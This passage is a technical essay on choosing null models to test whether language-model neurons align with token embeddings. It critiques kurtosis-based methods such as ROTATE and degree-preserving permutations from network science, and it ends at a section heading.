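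The main drawback is the compute required, since a p-value of 0.05 requires 19 complete training runs. A comparison can include too few models even when they are untrained and take almost no compute to generate. On two of Parra's benchmarks, every model trained on stories scored higher than every random one. But there were only three random models, and the difference wasn't significant after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.145).

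### When a checkpoint already contains the effect

Developers of some open models, including Pythia, publish checkpoints saved during training, and using these takes less compute than new training runs. A partly trained checkpoint is a suitable null model only if the effect under test hasn't appeared yet. Suppose the number of neurons in a layer that pass some threshold for similarity to a token embedding is 2 at step 0, 350 after the first 5% of training, and 400 at the end. The finished model has only 50 more such neurons than the early checkpoint, which is what the last 95% of training added. Someone who took this difference as a test of alignment in general would wrongly conclude that there was hardly any.

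It is therefore better to choose a checkpoint by what it can do than by its step number. Language models generally learn how common each word is before they learn to use context, so the last checkpoint that predicts no better than word frequencies alone would be a good baseline for the claim that alignment goes beyond frequency. It is safer still to plot the statistic over all checkpoints, as Avrahamy and colleagues do for the heavy tails of vocabulary projections. Each checkpoint's neurons should be compared with the embeddings from the same checkpoint, since McCann reports that the residual stream also rotates during a single run. Checkpoints from one run can show when alignment appears, but they can't provide a p-value because they aren't independent draws.

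## When is a heavy-tailed vocabulary projection evidence of alignment?

Avrahamy and colleagues take heavy tails in a neuron's vocabulary projection as a sign that the neuron encodes a clear concept, so they tracked these tails through training. A neuron that acts on a few tokens gives those tokens extreme scores and leaves the rest near the average. Measuring the tails doesn't require choosing a token or a cosine cutoff in advance. But a random direction's projection can also have heavy tails if some token vectors are much longer than others. A search for heavy-tailed directions will also find some close to any starting vector.

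### What excess kurtosis measures

If x is a neuron's score for a token, and m and σ are the mean and standard deviation of its scores over all V tokens, the excess kurtosis is

average of ((x − m) / σ)⁴, minus 3.

Subtracting 3 from the kurtosis makes it zero for a Gaussian. Because kurtosis uses the fourth power, a token ten standard deviations from the mean adds 10,000/V, where V is the vocabulary size, while one two standard deviations away adds only 16/V. Subtracting the mean, m, also removes any shift shared equally by all tokens, so centring the unembedding doesn't change the kurtosis of the dot products. Gurnee and colleagues applied the same statistic to activations, averaging over text instead of the vocabulary.

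Grozavescu and Girolami (2026), in *Search Dimension in Unlabeled Projection Pursuit*, give a formula for scores that fall into two groups. If a neuron shifts the scores of a share p of the tokens by Δ standard deviations, and both groups have the same spread, its excess kurtosis is

p(1 − p) Δ⁴ [1 − 6p(1 − p)] / [1 + p(1 − p) Δ²]².

In Llama 3's vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, a neuron that raises 50 tokens by eight standard deviations has an excess kurtosis of 1.5. The excess kurtosis becomes negative once the share of tokens raised passes 21%. A neuron that promotes all tokens beginning with a space, like the one Gurnee and colleagues found in GPT2-medium, may therefore have negative excess kurtosis even though its function is easy to describe in terms of tokens.

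### What a random direction scores

Let w be a random direction of length 1, and let s be the length of a token's centred vector. The token's dot product with w is roughly Gaussian with variance s²/d. Over the whole vocabulary, the scores are then a mixture of Gaussians with different widths. The variance of the mixture is E[s²]/d, where E is the average over tokens. A Gaussian's fourth moment is three times its squared variance, so the fourth moment of the mixture is 3E[s⁴]/d². Dividing by the squared variance and subtracting 3 gives an excess kurtosis of about

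3 (E[s⁴] / E[s²]² − 1).

The excess kurtosis of a random direction's vocabulary projection is zero only if all token vectors are equally long. Suppose 1% of them have four times the usual length, and let s be a vector's length relative to the usual. Then E[s²] = 0.99 + 0.01 × 16 = 1.15 and E[s⁴] = 0.99 + 0.01 × 256 = 3.55, so a random direction has an excess kurtosis of 3 × 3.55 / 1.15² − 3, or about 5.

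The derivation is a special case of a result that Persi Diaconis and David Freedman published in 1984. *Quantitative asymptotics of graphical projection pursuit* (2008) explains that their result applies to vectors that have nearly equal lengths and are nearly orthogonal. Most one-dimensional projections of such vectors are close to Gaussian, whatever structure the data have. Under weaker conditions, most projections look like a mixture of Gaussians with different widths, and *On Low-Dimensional Projections of High-Dimensional Distributions* (2011) proves that these conditions are necessary and sufficient.

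| Weight vector | Token vectors | Excess kurtosis |
|---|---|---|
| Random direction | Equal lengths | 0 |
| Random direction | Lengths vary as in GPT-2 small | 0.15 |
| Random direction | 1% are four times as long | 5 |
| Cosine of 0.3 with one token, d = 4,096 | Equal lengths | 1.1 |
| Raises 50 tokens by eight standard deviations | Equal lengths | 1.5 |
| Raises half the vocabulary by two standard deviations | Equal lengths | −0.5 |

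The GPT-2 figure uses the lengths that Luisto reports and assumes that centring leaves their relative spread unchanged. The excess kurtosis of 50,257 independent Gaussian values has a standard deviation of √(24/50,257) ≈ 0.022, so a score of 0.15 is almost seven standard deviations above zero. Nearly every random direction in GPT-2 would therefore count as significantly heavy-tailed in a test against a Gaussian.

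Dividing each centred token vector by its length, so that the scores are cosines, removes the effect. A random direction then has an excess kurtosis of almost exactly zero. But clusters of tokens can still produce a heavy tail. Suppose 1% of the tokens point in nearly the same direction, and a neuron in a 2,048-dimensional model has a cosine of 0.2 with all of them. Their scores are then about nine standard deviations above the rest, and the formula for two groups gives an excess kurtosis of about 19. Random directions almost never come that close to the cluster, so the result is highly significant under the isotropic null. It shows that the neuron distinguishes this cluster from other tokens, but not that it distinguishes any token in the cluster from the others in it.

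### Under-trained tokens

Some of the most extreme lengths belong to tokens that hardly appear in the model's training text. Developers usually train the tokenizer, which fixes the vocabulary, separately from the model and on a smaller dataset (*Fishing for Magikarp*, 2024). A string can therefore be in the vocabulary but occur rarely or never in the text used to train the model. *Fishing for Magikarp* calls such tokens under-trained and identifies them from the embedding weights and the tokenizer's configuration.

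They are better known as glitch tokens because models often mishandle them in prompts. *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models* (2024) describes tests that ask a model to repeat a token, spell it or give its length. When the token is a glitch token, the answer often omits it. The problem persists, and *GlitchPatch* (2026) proposes to repair such tokens by local retokenisation, without changing the model's weights.

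Masking known glitch tokens, as Avrahamy and colleagues do, removes the most extreme lengths but leaves the ordinary variation among well-trained tokens, which depends on token frequency. A random direction could therefore still score above zero.

### Do concept neurons have high kurtosis?

Avrahamy and colleagues support the link between kurtosis and meaning by reporting that known concept neurons rank at the 90th and 95th percentiles of kurtosis. Comparing neurons within a model controls well for token lengths, because they all use the same unembedding. The problem is that these known neurons were selected partly by their top tokens. In *Intrinsic Evaluation of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, Hong, Yu and colleagues (2024) started with the output weights of 352,256 neurons in each of two models, LLaMA-2-7B-chat and OLMo-7B. They discarded 30% by average score, had GPT-4 rate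 how clearly the top tokens of the rest expressed a concept, and reviewed the best by hand, which left 130 neurons in LLaMA and 245 in OLMo.

Hong and colleagues then added noise to each neuron's weights and kept the neuron only if the model's answers changed for questions about its concept but not for questions about others. About a fifth of the LLaMA neurons and a quarter of the OLMo neurons failed. The remaining 285 were thus shown to affect the model's answers about concepts such as Harry Potter or Netflix. But the researchers had first chosen these neurons because the top tokens in their projections were clearly related, and such neurons tend to have high kurtosis. They also took neurons only from middle and upper layers, so a fair percentile would compare each neuron with others in its layer. Choosing neurons by their effects or activations first and then computing kurtosis would provide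 independent evidence.

### Does the rise during training show learned alignment?

Avrahamy and colleagues also computed the median kurtosis of output weights at checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B over 4 trillion training tokens. The median started near zero, rose sharply early in training and then levelled off. They conclude that training produces the structure.

Training changes the unembedding matrix as well as the neurons, so a rise in scores during training could come from either. At initialisation, all token vectors have nearly the same length, so every direction scores close to zero. Once training has made the lengths unequal, even a random direction scores above zero. Comparison with a reinitialised model can't separate the two causes, because it replaces both the neurons and the matrix. Projecting random directions through the trained matrix at each checkpoint would show how much of the rise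 they reproduce. This control requires only matrix multiplication, but the paper omits it from both its analysis of training and its ablations of the method.

Differences in kurtosis between layers are better evidence of alignment than its rise over time. Kurtosis was highest around layers 15 to 20 and in the final layers. At a given checkpoint, every layer's output weights go through the same unembedding, so unequal token lengths raise the baseline equally for all layers and can't explain why some score higher. The neurons themselves must differ, but those in the high-scoring layers may share a lean towards a cluster of tokens rather than align with individual ones.

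### How ROTATE searches for heavy tails

A neuron that mixes several concepts can have low kurtosis even if each concept involves only a few tokens. Grozavescu and Girolami prove a simple version of this. If a heavy-tailed part with excess kurtosis κ supplies a share r of the variance and independent Gaussian noise supplies the rest, their sum has an excess kurtosis of r²κ. For example, if the heavy-tailed part supplies a quarter of the variance, the sum has only a sixteenth of that part's excess kurtosis.

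Avrahamy and colleagues' method, ROTATE, tries to undo the mixing. It turns the neuron's weight vector w towards nearby directions with heavier tails, which they call vocabulary channels:

1. Reflect w to get a new vector v = w(I − 2hhᵀ/|h|²), where I is the identity matrix and h starts as a random vector.
2. Project v through the unembedding, set the scores of excluded tokens to zero, and compute the excess kurtosis γ.
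3. Adjust h by gradient descent to minimise −λ log(1 + γ) + (1 − cos(v, w)), where λ sets how much kurtosis counts compared with staying near the neuron.
4. Save v as a channel, exclude the tokens with extreme scores, and start again from w, up to 50 times.

The reflection keeps the vector's length but can turn it in any direction. Excluding tokens prevents the search from finding the same channel again. When the researchers ran 20 searches per neuron without excluding tokens, the searches mostly found similar tokens.

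One of their examples is neuron 9005 in layer 18 of Gemma-2-2B, which has a channel for "until" in its gate weights and another in its input weights. On phrases such as "it wasn't until 1817", the gate opens while the input weights give a negative value, so the neuron's activation is strongly negative. Its output channels include one for "wasn't" and "didn't" and another for words meaning "until" in several languages. The negative activation reverses the sign of the output, so the neuron promotes these words.

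### Why the null model needs the same search

A channel's high kurtosis is not by itself evidence of alignment, because the search selects for it. Suppose that w were a random vector and that the token vectors of a model the size of Llama-3.1-8B (4,096 dimensions and 128,256 tokens) were noise. A direction pointing straight at any one token would still give that token a score of √4,096 = 64 standard deviations, which alone would raise the excess kurtosis to about 120.

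The penalty for moving away from w is too weak to prevent this. With λ = 0.3, the value that did best in Avrahamy and colleagues' tuning, the best compromise has a cosine of about 0.6 with the random vector and an excess kurtosis of about 60. The kurtosis term improves the objective by 0.3 × ln(61) ≈ 1.23, while moving away from w worsens it by only 0.4. The neuron would seem to contain a channel for an unrelated token.

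Statisticians know this problem from projection pursuit, a family of methods that look for the least Gaussian projections of a dataset. Bickel, Kur and Nadler (2018), in *Projection pursuit in high dimensions*, show that such a search can find apparent structure in purely Gaussian data when there are many dimensions compared with the number of data points. With tokens as the data points, Llama has 31 times as many points (V) as dimensions (d), but kurtosis is so sensitive to single points that the relevant quantity is d²/V, which is 131. Grozavescu and Girolami find the same kind of failure for searches that minimise kurtosis. With enough noise dimensions, the lowest possible excess kurtosis, −2, occurs in a direction that contains no signal.

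The remedy is to run ROTATE on random vectors, with the trained unembedding and the same λ, exclusions and number of channels, and compare the best kurtosis for each neuron with the best for each random vector. Avrahamy and colleagues don't include such a run among their baselines or ablations. It would take little compute, since processing 100 neurons in a layer takes less than 30 minutes on one GPU. To allow for directions in which the layer's neurons tend to point, one could also run the search on random mixtures of those neurons.

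Several of the paper's other checks would be more informative with this control:

- Fifty channels together account for nearly all of a neuron's length. Random vectors might do almost as well, because the objective keeps every channel near w. If 50 channels each have a cosine of 0.6 with w and are otherwise unrelated, their average has a cosine of 0.98 with it.
- Four runs with different seeds found similar channels, with a mean cosine of 0.9 between matched pairs. But a random reflection barely moves a vector in thousands of dimensions, so all four runs began close to w. Runs on a random vector might agree just as well.
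- The top 50 tokens of a channel have a median rank of 122,302 out of 256,000 in the neuron's own projection. Avrahamy and colleagues take this to mean that channels reveal tokens that the ordinary projection misses. Tokens chosen at random would have a median rank of 128,000, so it is also what one would expect if the search mostly found tokens unrelated to the neuron.

However, the last result is not entirely random. About 2.9% of the channel tokens were among the neuron's own top 200, compared with 0.08% expected by chance. Some channels also have their meaningful tokens at the negative end, so the tokens at the top are arbitrary.

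Another way to check a channel is to search for it using half of the vocabulary and compute the kurtosis on the other half. A channel for "until" should also give high scores to "Until" or "hasta" if these are in the second half, while a direction that fits one arbitrary token should score near zero there. The check would miss real alignment with a token that has no closely related tokens. Grozavescu and Girolami also found in their experiments that held-out data exposed false directions but couldn't recover the true one if the search had never proposed it.

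### Tests with real activations

Avrahamy and colleagues use evidence beyond kurtosis. To test whether a channel describes what the neuron does, they had a language model write 40 sentences that should activate the neuron, given the channel's description, and 40 that should not. A channel passed if the peak activations were significantly higher for the first group (p < 0.05). Between 46% and 71% of channels passed in the layers they studied most closely, while random baselines passed 20% to 25% of the time. The baselines are essential because they pass far more often than the 5% that the significance level would suggest.

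Another test measured how much of a neuron's behaviour the channels cover. A language model was given a text that activates the neuron and had to pick the matching channel's description from five, four of which belonged to other neurons. It was right 49% to 60% of the time, compared with 36% to 49% for descriptions based on sparse autoencoders and 20% by chance.

Simpler methods that use only weights did badly on both tests with Gemma:

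| Method | Channels that pass the sentence test | Correct descriptions picked |
|---|---|---|
| ROTATE | 46–47% | 55–60% |
| Take the neuron's top 50 tokens, exclude them and repeat | 10% | 4% |
| FastICA, a standard kurtosis search, on the token vectors most similar to the neuron | 25% | 18% |

These comparisons make it unlikely that the channels are only noise. FastICA also maximises kurtosis, so its poor result suggests that high kurtosis alone is not enough. But the comparison doesn't show how much of ROTATE's advantage comes from kurtosis and how much from staying near the neuron. The prompt for describing a channel includes its top tokens and up to five texts that activate it strongly. Any direction with a high cosine to the neuron will tend to respond to some of the same texts, so its description could predict the neuron's activations even if its top tokens were arbitrary. A suitable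 control would describe, in the same way, random directions with the same cosine to the neuron as the real channels.

The ablations raise a similar question. Removing a channel from the neuron's weights reduced the activation to nearly zero on texts assigned to that channel and left it almost unchanged on texts assigned to other channels. But the researchers assigned each text to the channel with the highest dot product, so removing that channel would tend to have the largest effect on that text whatever set of directions they used.

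In an experiment on output weights, the neuron's vector was inserted into the model as if it were a token, and the model put it into words. Removing a channel made its top 50 tokens 87% to 90% rarer in the model's answers, while removing a different channel made them 14% to 24% more common. Some drop is expected, because the removed component points towards those tokens. The frequency before removal is harder to explain by chance. For neuron 9005, about 18% of the words the model produced came from the top 50 tokens of the "wasn't" channel, out of a vocabulary of 256,000. The same experiment could test whether a search started from a random vector would find a channel whose tokens appear about as often.

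## What does a permutation that keeps each token's popularity test?

When a researcher lists the nearest tokens to every neuron in a layer, some tokens appear in far more lists than others, and two popular tokens will share many lists by chance. Network scientists handle this problem by comparing a network with random networks in which every node keeps its number of links, called its degree. Applied to tokens, a degree-preserving permutation tests whether two tokens share more lists than their popularity predicts. It can't test whether neurons align with tokens. It also doesn't account for similarity between token vectors, so even the lists of random directions can appear to have shared meaning.

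### Rewiring a protein network

Maslov and Sneppen (2002), in *Specificity and stability in topology of protein networks*, analyzed 4,549 interactions between 3,278 yeast proteins. Most of the proteins have only a few partners, but some have around a hundred. The researchers wanted to know whether these highly connected proteins, or hubs, tend to interact with one another, so they rewired the network at random with the swap that ecologists use on tables of species and islands. The swap replaces two links A → B and C → D with A → D and C → B.

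Maslov and Sneppen found 20 links among 15 of the best-connected proteins. The rewired networks had 56 such links on average, with a standard deviation of 7.5, so these hubs link to each other less often than expected given how many partners they have. Assuming that all pairs of proteins are equally likely to interact would suggest the opposite, because it predicts only about 0.09 links among the 15. The hubs also share fewer partners than the rewired networks predict, at 418 compared with 653 ± 56.

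The null model also had to allow for how biologists collect the data. Each experiment tests a "bait" protein against a "prey" protein, and baits with any partners averaged about 3, while preys averaged 1.8. Maslov and Sneppen therefore preserved both each protein's number of links as bait and its number as prey.

### Network motifs and the spatial objection

Milo and colleagues (2002), in *Network Motifs*, used rewiring to test patterns of three or four nodes. They called a pattern a motif if fewer than 1% of the rewired networks contained it at least as often as the real network did. One three-node pattern is the feed-forward loop, in which X links to Y and both link to Z. One four-node pattern is the bi-fan, in which X and Y both link to Z and W. When they tested four-node patterns, they also kept the number of each three-node pattern the same, because a four-node pattern could otherwise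 qualify as a motif just by containing a common three-node one.

One of their networks, made up of 252 nerve cells of the worm *C. elegans*, had 125 feed-forward loops, compared with 90 ± 10 in the rewired networks, and 127 bi-fans, compared with 55 ± 13. Gene regulation networks had the same two motifs, and Milo and colleagues suggested that both kinds of network need them to process information.

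Artzy-Randrup and colleagues (2004), in *Comment on "Network Motifs"*, objected that nerve cells mostly connect to their neighbours. They placed 900 nodes on a grid and linked them at random, making links between distant nodes less likely. The links had no function, yet the counts of feed-forward loops, bi-fans and a third motif from the worm were all more than two standard deviations above the average of 2,000 rewired networks. Nearby nodes tend to have the same neighbours, and rewiring destroys this clustering because it ignores distance.

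In their second example, which had no spatial layout, they grew networks in which each new node was more likely to link to nodes that already had many links. Feed-forward loops were significantly common when the links pointed from older nodes to newer ones, but significantly rare when each link pointed in a random direction.

The original team replied in the same issue of *Science* with *Response to comment on "network motifs"* (2004). Two of its members, Itzkovitz and Alon, then calculated which patterns distance alone would produce in *Subgraphs and network motifs in geometric networks* (2004). The links in a triangle of three nodes can point in eight ways. Two of these are feedback loops, where the links run in a circle, and the other six are feed-forward loops. If links depend only on distance, there should be one feedback loop for every three feed-forward loops. The worm has one for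 every 22, and none among its strongest connections.

Itzkovitz and Alon concluded that simple geometry can't explain the worm's motifs. But links that mostly run one way, for instance from sensory cells in the head to motor cells, also produce few feedback loops. A model with this bias matched several ratios in the full network, but it couldn't explain the many pairs of cells that connect in both directions and didn't fit the network of strong connections.

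*Applying network motif analysis to transformer attribution* looks for motifs in 99 attribution graphs, which show how a language model's internal features influence one another and the model's output on a given prompt. Influence in a transformer runs only from earlier layers to later ones, so a triangle between layers can only be a feed-forward loop. A null model for these graphs should therefore keep the order of the layers as well as the degrees.

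### Keeping distances and other dependencies

*Configuring Random Graph Models with Fixed Degree Sequences* (Fosdick, Larremore and colleagues, 2016) describes how the dispute over the worm led to null models for brain networks that account for spatial structure. A simple way to do this is to accept a swap only if the new connections are about as long as the old ones. The random network then keeps both the degrees and the tendency of neighbours to connect.

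A shuffle can destroy dependencies other than distance. Szilagyi, Gulyas and colleagues (2026), in *Signed motif analysis of the Caenorhabditis elegans neuronal network*, studied which combinations of excitatory and inhibitory connections are unusually common in the worm. They kept all 3,638 connections in place and randomised their signs in two ways. Compared with networks whose signs were shuffled directly, the worm had 179 patterns that were significantly more common. When they instead shuffled the cells' neurotransmitters, which largely determine the signs, only 49 patterns were significantly more common. Two patterns were significantly rare under the direct shuffle but significantly common under the neurotransmitter shuffle.

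The difference between 179 and 49 likely arises because changing one cell's neurotransmitter can change the signs of many connections at once, which makes the random counts vary more. The tokens in a neuron's list are similarly dependent, because a small change in the neuron's direction can bring several related tokens into the list together.

### Dividing by what popularity predicts

A network has a "rich club" if its hubs are densely linked to one another. The usual measure is the share of possible links that exist among nodes with a degree above k,

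φ(k) = 2E / [N(N − 1)],

where N is the number of such nodes and E the number of links among them. *Detecting rich-club ordering in complex networks* shows that φ(k) rises with k even in completely random networks, since nodes with more links are more likely to be linked to each other. Researchers therefore divide it by its average in random networks with the same degrees, and look for a ratio above 1.

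This ratio measures how densely hubs are linked relative to rewired networks, while φ(k) measures the density itself. Suppose ten hubs have 30 of their 45 possible links, while rewired networks have 36 on average. The hubs are densely connected, with φ ≈ 0.67, but the ratio is below 1, at 30/36 ≈ 0.83. *Ensembles related to the rich-club coefficient for non-evolving networks* (2008) makes this point about the Internet, where the ratio is below 1 for almost all values of k. The paper recommends calling the ratio a relative coefficient and not confusing it with the density of links among hubs. It also reports that two networks grown by the same rule can give contradictory results.

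### Building the neuron-token network

Rewiring can be applied to neurons and tokens by giving each neuron a list of its k nearest tokens, for example the ten with the highest cosine similarity, and linking it to each of them. Every neuron then has k links, and a token's degree is the number of lists that contain it. A bi-fan is a pair of neurons whose lists share two tokens. The permutation repeatedly picks two neurons and one token from each neuron's list, then swaps the tokens unless that would put the same token in a list twice.

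Fosdick and colleagues stress that there are several configuration models, which are random networks with fixed degrees. Researchers must decide whether a node can link to itself, whether two nodes can share more than one link, and, if either is allowed, whether networks that differ only in which link ends are joined count as different. In a network of 9,072 researchers in computational geometry, these choices affected even the sign of the expected correlation between the degrees of co-authors.

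Lists of distinct tokens avoid most of these complications, since a neuron can't link to itself or twice to the same token. But merging "coming" and "Coming" into a single word can give a neuron two links to that word, and the choice of model then matters again. Weighting each link by its cosine causes a different difficulty. According to Fosdick and colleagues, how to randomise links and weights while keeping every node's degree and total weight is an open problem.

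A common shortcut is to cut every link in half and join the halves at random. With 10,000 lists of ten tokens, a token that belongs in 500 lists would appear twice in the same list about 11 times per random network. Deleting the duplicates would make popular tokens less popular. After a critic pointed out that this pairing method is biased, Itzkovitz, Milo and colleagues (2004) clarified in *Reply to "Comment on 'Subgraphs in random networks'"* that they had used swaps for networks without duplicate links.

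### Why some tokens become hubs

In high-dimensional data, most points are nearly the same distance apart. A point slightly closer to the centre than the rest can therefore be among the nearest neighbours of many others without being especially close to any of them. *Prediction Hubs are Context-Informed Frequent Tokens in LLMs* (Nielsen, Macocco and Baroni, 2025) looked for such points in five language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

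One experiment used the unembedding vectors to find the ten nearest tokens of every token. A token appeared in ten of these lists on average, and counted as a hub if it appeared in at least 100. With vectors scaled to equal length, which gives the same ranking as cosine, Llama-3-8B had 157 hubs, and the most popular token was in 9,633 lists. OLMo-7B had only two hubs, the larger in 153 lists. Most of the hubs were junk, such as fragments of code or long runs of spaces, and their popularity did not follow their frequency in text.

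Nielsen and colleagues found different hubs when they listed the ten most probable next tokens for each of 50,000 text fragments. Every model had about 500 hubs. The most popular tokens, which were line breaks, commas and words such as "and" and "the", appeared in more than 11,000 lists. On one set of texts, Pythia-6.9B was right 39% of the time when its top prediction was a hub and 28% when it wasn't, so these hubs are often good guesses.

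Neither experiment used neurons, whose lists could have either common words or junk tokens as hubs. Common words may be hubs because many neurons really promote or detect them, while junk hubs more likely come from how the vectors are arranged.

Small differences are enough to make a token popular. Among 50,000 tokens ranked by dot product with random directions, a token whose vector is 10% longer than the rest would appear in about three times as many top-ten lists as an ordinary token. If the tokens are instead ranked by cosine with the neurons of GPT-2 small, a token whose average cosine is 0.07 higher than that of other tokens would appear in about 5% of the top-ten lists, compared with 0.02% for an average token.

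Hubs can also develop late in training. Using the cosine ranking, Nielsen and colleagues found no token-to-token hubs in Pythia after 512, 4,000 or 16,000 steps, but they found 8 after 64,000 steps and 213 in the final model, after 143,000 steps. An untrained or early checkpoint is therefore a poor baseline for how often tokens share lists.

### Two hub tokens in 10,000 lists

Suppose a layer has 10,000 neurons, the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, and each neuron's list contains ten tokens. One token appears in 500 lists, another appears in 400, and 25 lists contain both.

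If each list were a random draw from the vocabulary, the expected number of lists with both tokens would be

10,000 × (10 / 50,000) × (9 / 49,999) ≈ 0.0004.

The observed 25 is about 70,000 times higher. But this null model keeps only the length of the lists. Fosdick and colleagues describe an early use of this approach in a 1938 study by Jacob Moreno and Helen Jennings, who asked 26 girls at a training school to name three preferred dining partners. In their random networks, each girl still made three choices, but the number of times she was chosen could change.

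Keeping the popularity of both tokens raises the expected number to

500 × 400 / 10,000 = 20.

This calculation allows the lists to vary in length. If every list must keep exactly ten tokens, the first token takes up one place in each of its 500 lists, leaving 4,500 places in those lists for other tokens. The other tokens have 99,500 links in total, so the expected number of lists containing both tokens is about 400 × 4,500 / 99,500 ≈ 18.

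| What the null model keeps | Expected lists with both tokens | Chance of 25 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Length of each list | 0.0004 | Practically zero |
| Popularity of each token | 20 | About 1 in 7 |
| Both | 18 | About 1 in 15 |

The two tokens may therefore share 25 lists just because both are popular. Searching all pairs among 200 hub tokens would involve 19,900 comparisons, and a pair this popular would need to share about 40 lists to pass a Bonferroni correction.

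Rare tokens need the same caution. If all 50,000 tokens were equally popular, each would appear in two lists, and about 20 of the 1.25 billion pairs of tokens would share both lists by chance. Each of those pairs would look like a case of two neurons that detect the same two tokens.

The permutation can change little about which lists contain an extremely popular token. *Generalized Rich-Club Ordering in Networks* (2018) notes a similar problem with rich clubs, where rewired networks can have a coefficient too close to the original's. Suppose the first token appeared in 9,900 of the 10,000 lists. Even if all 400 lists with the second token also contained the first, the p-value would be at least 0.01.

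### Why this can't test alignment

The permutation keeps the number of links. Every direction has ten nearest tokens, whether their cosines with it are 0.15 or 0.9, so a layer of random vectors has 100,000 links, just like the real layer.

If neurons are linked only to tokens above some cosine, the number of links measures alignment, but the permutation still can't test it. Every rewired network has as many links as the real one, so the p-value is always 1. Testing whether there are more links than expected by chance requires changing the neurons' directions and recomputing their cosines with the tokens.

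The permutation also takes each token's popularity as given, so if training made 500 neurons promote the comma, the test can't detect it. Ecologists call this the Narcissus effect. The test can rule out popularity as the reason two tokens appear together in many lists. If it does, the cause may be the neurons or the similarity of the two token vectors.

### Similar tokens and the spatial objection

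Similar tokens, such as "coming" and "Coming", often appear together even in the lists of random directions. Suppose the vocabulary has 10,000 such pairs, each with a cosine of 0.7, and the vectors are otherwise unrelated. These pairs would then appear together about 2,300 times in the lists of 10,000 random directions, compared with about 4 times in a rewired network.

Compared with the rewired network, the lists of random directions look meaningful for the same reason that the toy grid seemed full of functional motifs. Itzkovitz and Alon point out that the distance in such networks can be closeness in an abstract space as well as physical distance. They also show that when links depend on distance, every pattern with at least as many links as nodes becomes a motif if the network is large enough. This includes the bi-fan, which has four nodes and four links. Artzy-Randrup and colleagues'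 objection therefore applies directly to pairs of tokens that share lists.

Measuring shared meaning by the cosine similarity between token embeddings can produce a false positive even if no two tokens are related. In GPT-2 small, a random direction's ten nearest tokens would have an average cosine of about 0.137 with it. Their average cosine with each other would then be about 0.137² ≈ 0.019, because all ten point partly in that direction. In a rewired list, the average would be close to zero, with a standard deviation of about 0.005, so a typical random direction would be more than three standard deviations above the null. The test needs a measure of meaning that doesn't come from the same vectors, such as predefined categories or ratings by annotators who don't know which lists are real.

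The distance-preserving swap used for brains does not work for these lists. Many pairs of nearby nerve cells are unconnected, so a swap can often replace one short connection with another. But a neuron's list already contains all its nearest tokens, so any token swapped in from another list must be farther away. After many swaps, a list may combine tokens that are not the nearest neighbours of any direction. Keeping the similarities between tokens requires generating new directions and looking up their nearest tokens.

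| Null model | Similarity between tokens | Popularity of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Rewire the lists | Lost | Kept exactly |
| Rotate the neurons at random | Kept | Kept only if it comes from the token vectors alone, such as their lengths |
| Mix the neurons of the layer | Kept | Kept roughly, if most of it comes from directions in which the layer has large weights |
| Draw random vectors with the same nearest token and cosine as each neuron | Kept | Kept for the nearest token only |

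The null model in the last row suits claims about the tokens in a neuron's list other than the nearest one. Each random vector combines the neuron's component along its nearest token with a random component at right angles to that token, scaled to the length of the component it replaces. If the neuron's cosine with the token is well above chance, that token will nearly always remain the nearest. One then compares the other nine tokens in the neuron's list with those in the lists of many such vectors.

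Suppose a neuron in Llama-3.2-1B has a cosine of 0.3 with "coming". The tokens "coming" and "Coming" have a cosine of 0.7 with each other, so a random vector with the same cosine to "coming" as the neuron would have an expected cosine of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 with "Coming". A cosine of about 0.08 is enough for an unrelated token to reach the top ten, so "Coming" would appear in practically every such vector's list. Most tokens with a cosine of 0.4 to "coming" would also appear, unless there are too many of them to fit. The neuron in that model whose top tokens are "coming" and its variants may well respond to or promote the word, but the variants add almost no evidence beyond the match with "coming" itself. A list with "coming", "arrival" and "approaching" would be evidence of a broader concept only if random vectors equally close to "coming" rarely had the other two tokens in their lists.

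## How can one tell whether a null model is too easy or too hard to beat?

A null model is too easy to beat if neurons with no special relation to any token often pass the test, and too hard if neurons that do match a token often fail it. These errors are false positives and false negatives, and a test's power is the share of real effects it detects. Researchers can count both errors on artificial weights that they build themselves, but not on a trained model's weights, because nobody knows for certain which of its neurons match a token.

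### Counting false alarms in a mock layer

To count false positives, one can build a mock layer that has the awkward features of a real one, such as a lean towards the mean embedding or an outlier coordinate, but no match between particular neurons and tokens. About 5% of the mock neurons should pass a test at the 5% level.

The table gives the expected results for single-neuron tests with 2,048 dimensions and 128,256 tokens. In the second row, the mean embedding accounts for 25% of each token's squared length. In the third, one principal component accounts for 20% of the squared length of every neuron and token, and its sign is random for each. Sign flips randomise the signs of a neuron's components but keep their squared lengths.

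| Mock neurons | Random rotation | Random rotation, centred embeddings | Sign flips, centred embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random directions | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 4% of squared length along the mean embedding | Nearly 100% | 3% | 5% |
| 20% of squared length in the shared component | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% | 5% |

Only sign flips give the correct rate in every row, but this doesn't prove that they are the best null model for real neurons.

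### Planting alignment of known strength

To count false negatives, one plants alignment in some of the mock neurons:

w = a·e + √(1 − a²)·r,

where e is a token embedding of length 1 and r is a random direction of length 1 at right angles to e. The cosine between w and e is then exactly a.

In a layer the size of those in Llama-3.2-1B, with d = 2,048, a planted cosine of 0.13 passes the threshold of 0.112 for one neuron but fails the threshold of 0.145 for the whole layer. Both results are correct. The p-value is about 0.0005 for a neuron chosen in advance. But a layer of 8,192 random directions would contain about four that come this close to some token, so a researcher who found the neuron by searching the layer has little evidence of alignment.

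Power also depends on how many neurons are aligned. If 100 neurons in the layer have a planted cosine of 0.13, the layer-wide threshold detects none of them. The Benjamini–Hochberg method, which limits the expected share of false discoveries, would report all 100, plus about five others that pass by chance.

With real embeddings, planting a signal along the full embedding e also aligns the neuron with other tokens, because the embeddings share a nonzero mean. If that mean accounts for 25% of each token's squared length, a neuron with a planted cosine of 0.2 with "cat" also gains a cosine of about 0.05 with every other token. Planting along the centred embedding, e minus the mean, avoids this.

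Planting an alignment can also show that a test fails because of its statistic rather than its null model. Suppose, in the table's third row, that a neuron is given an alignment of 0.13 with the part of a token's embedding outside the shared component. Its cosine with the whole embedding is about 0.31 if the shared component has the same sign in the neuron and the token, and about −0.08 if it doesn't. Sign flips put the 5% threshold near 0.29, so the test detects only about half of the planted neurons. Removing the shared component from neurons and tokens before computing cosines raises the planted cosine to about 0.15 and lowers the threshold to about 0.11, and the test then detects all the planted neurons.

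### Why a similar benchmark misled ecologists

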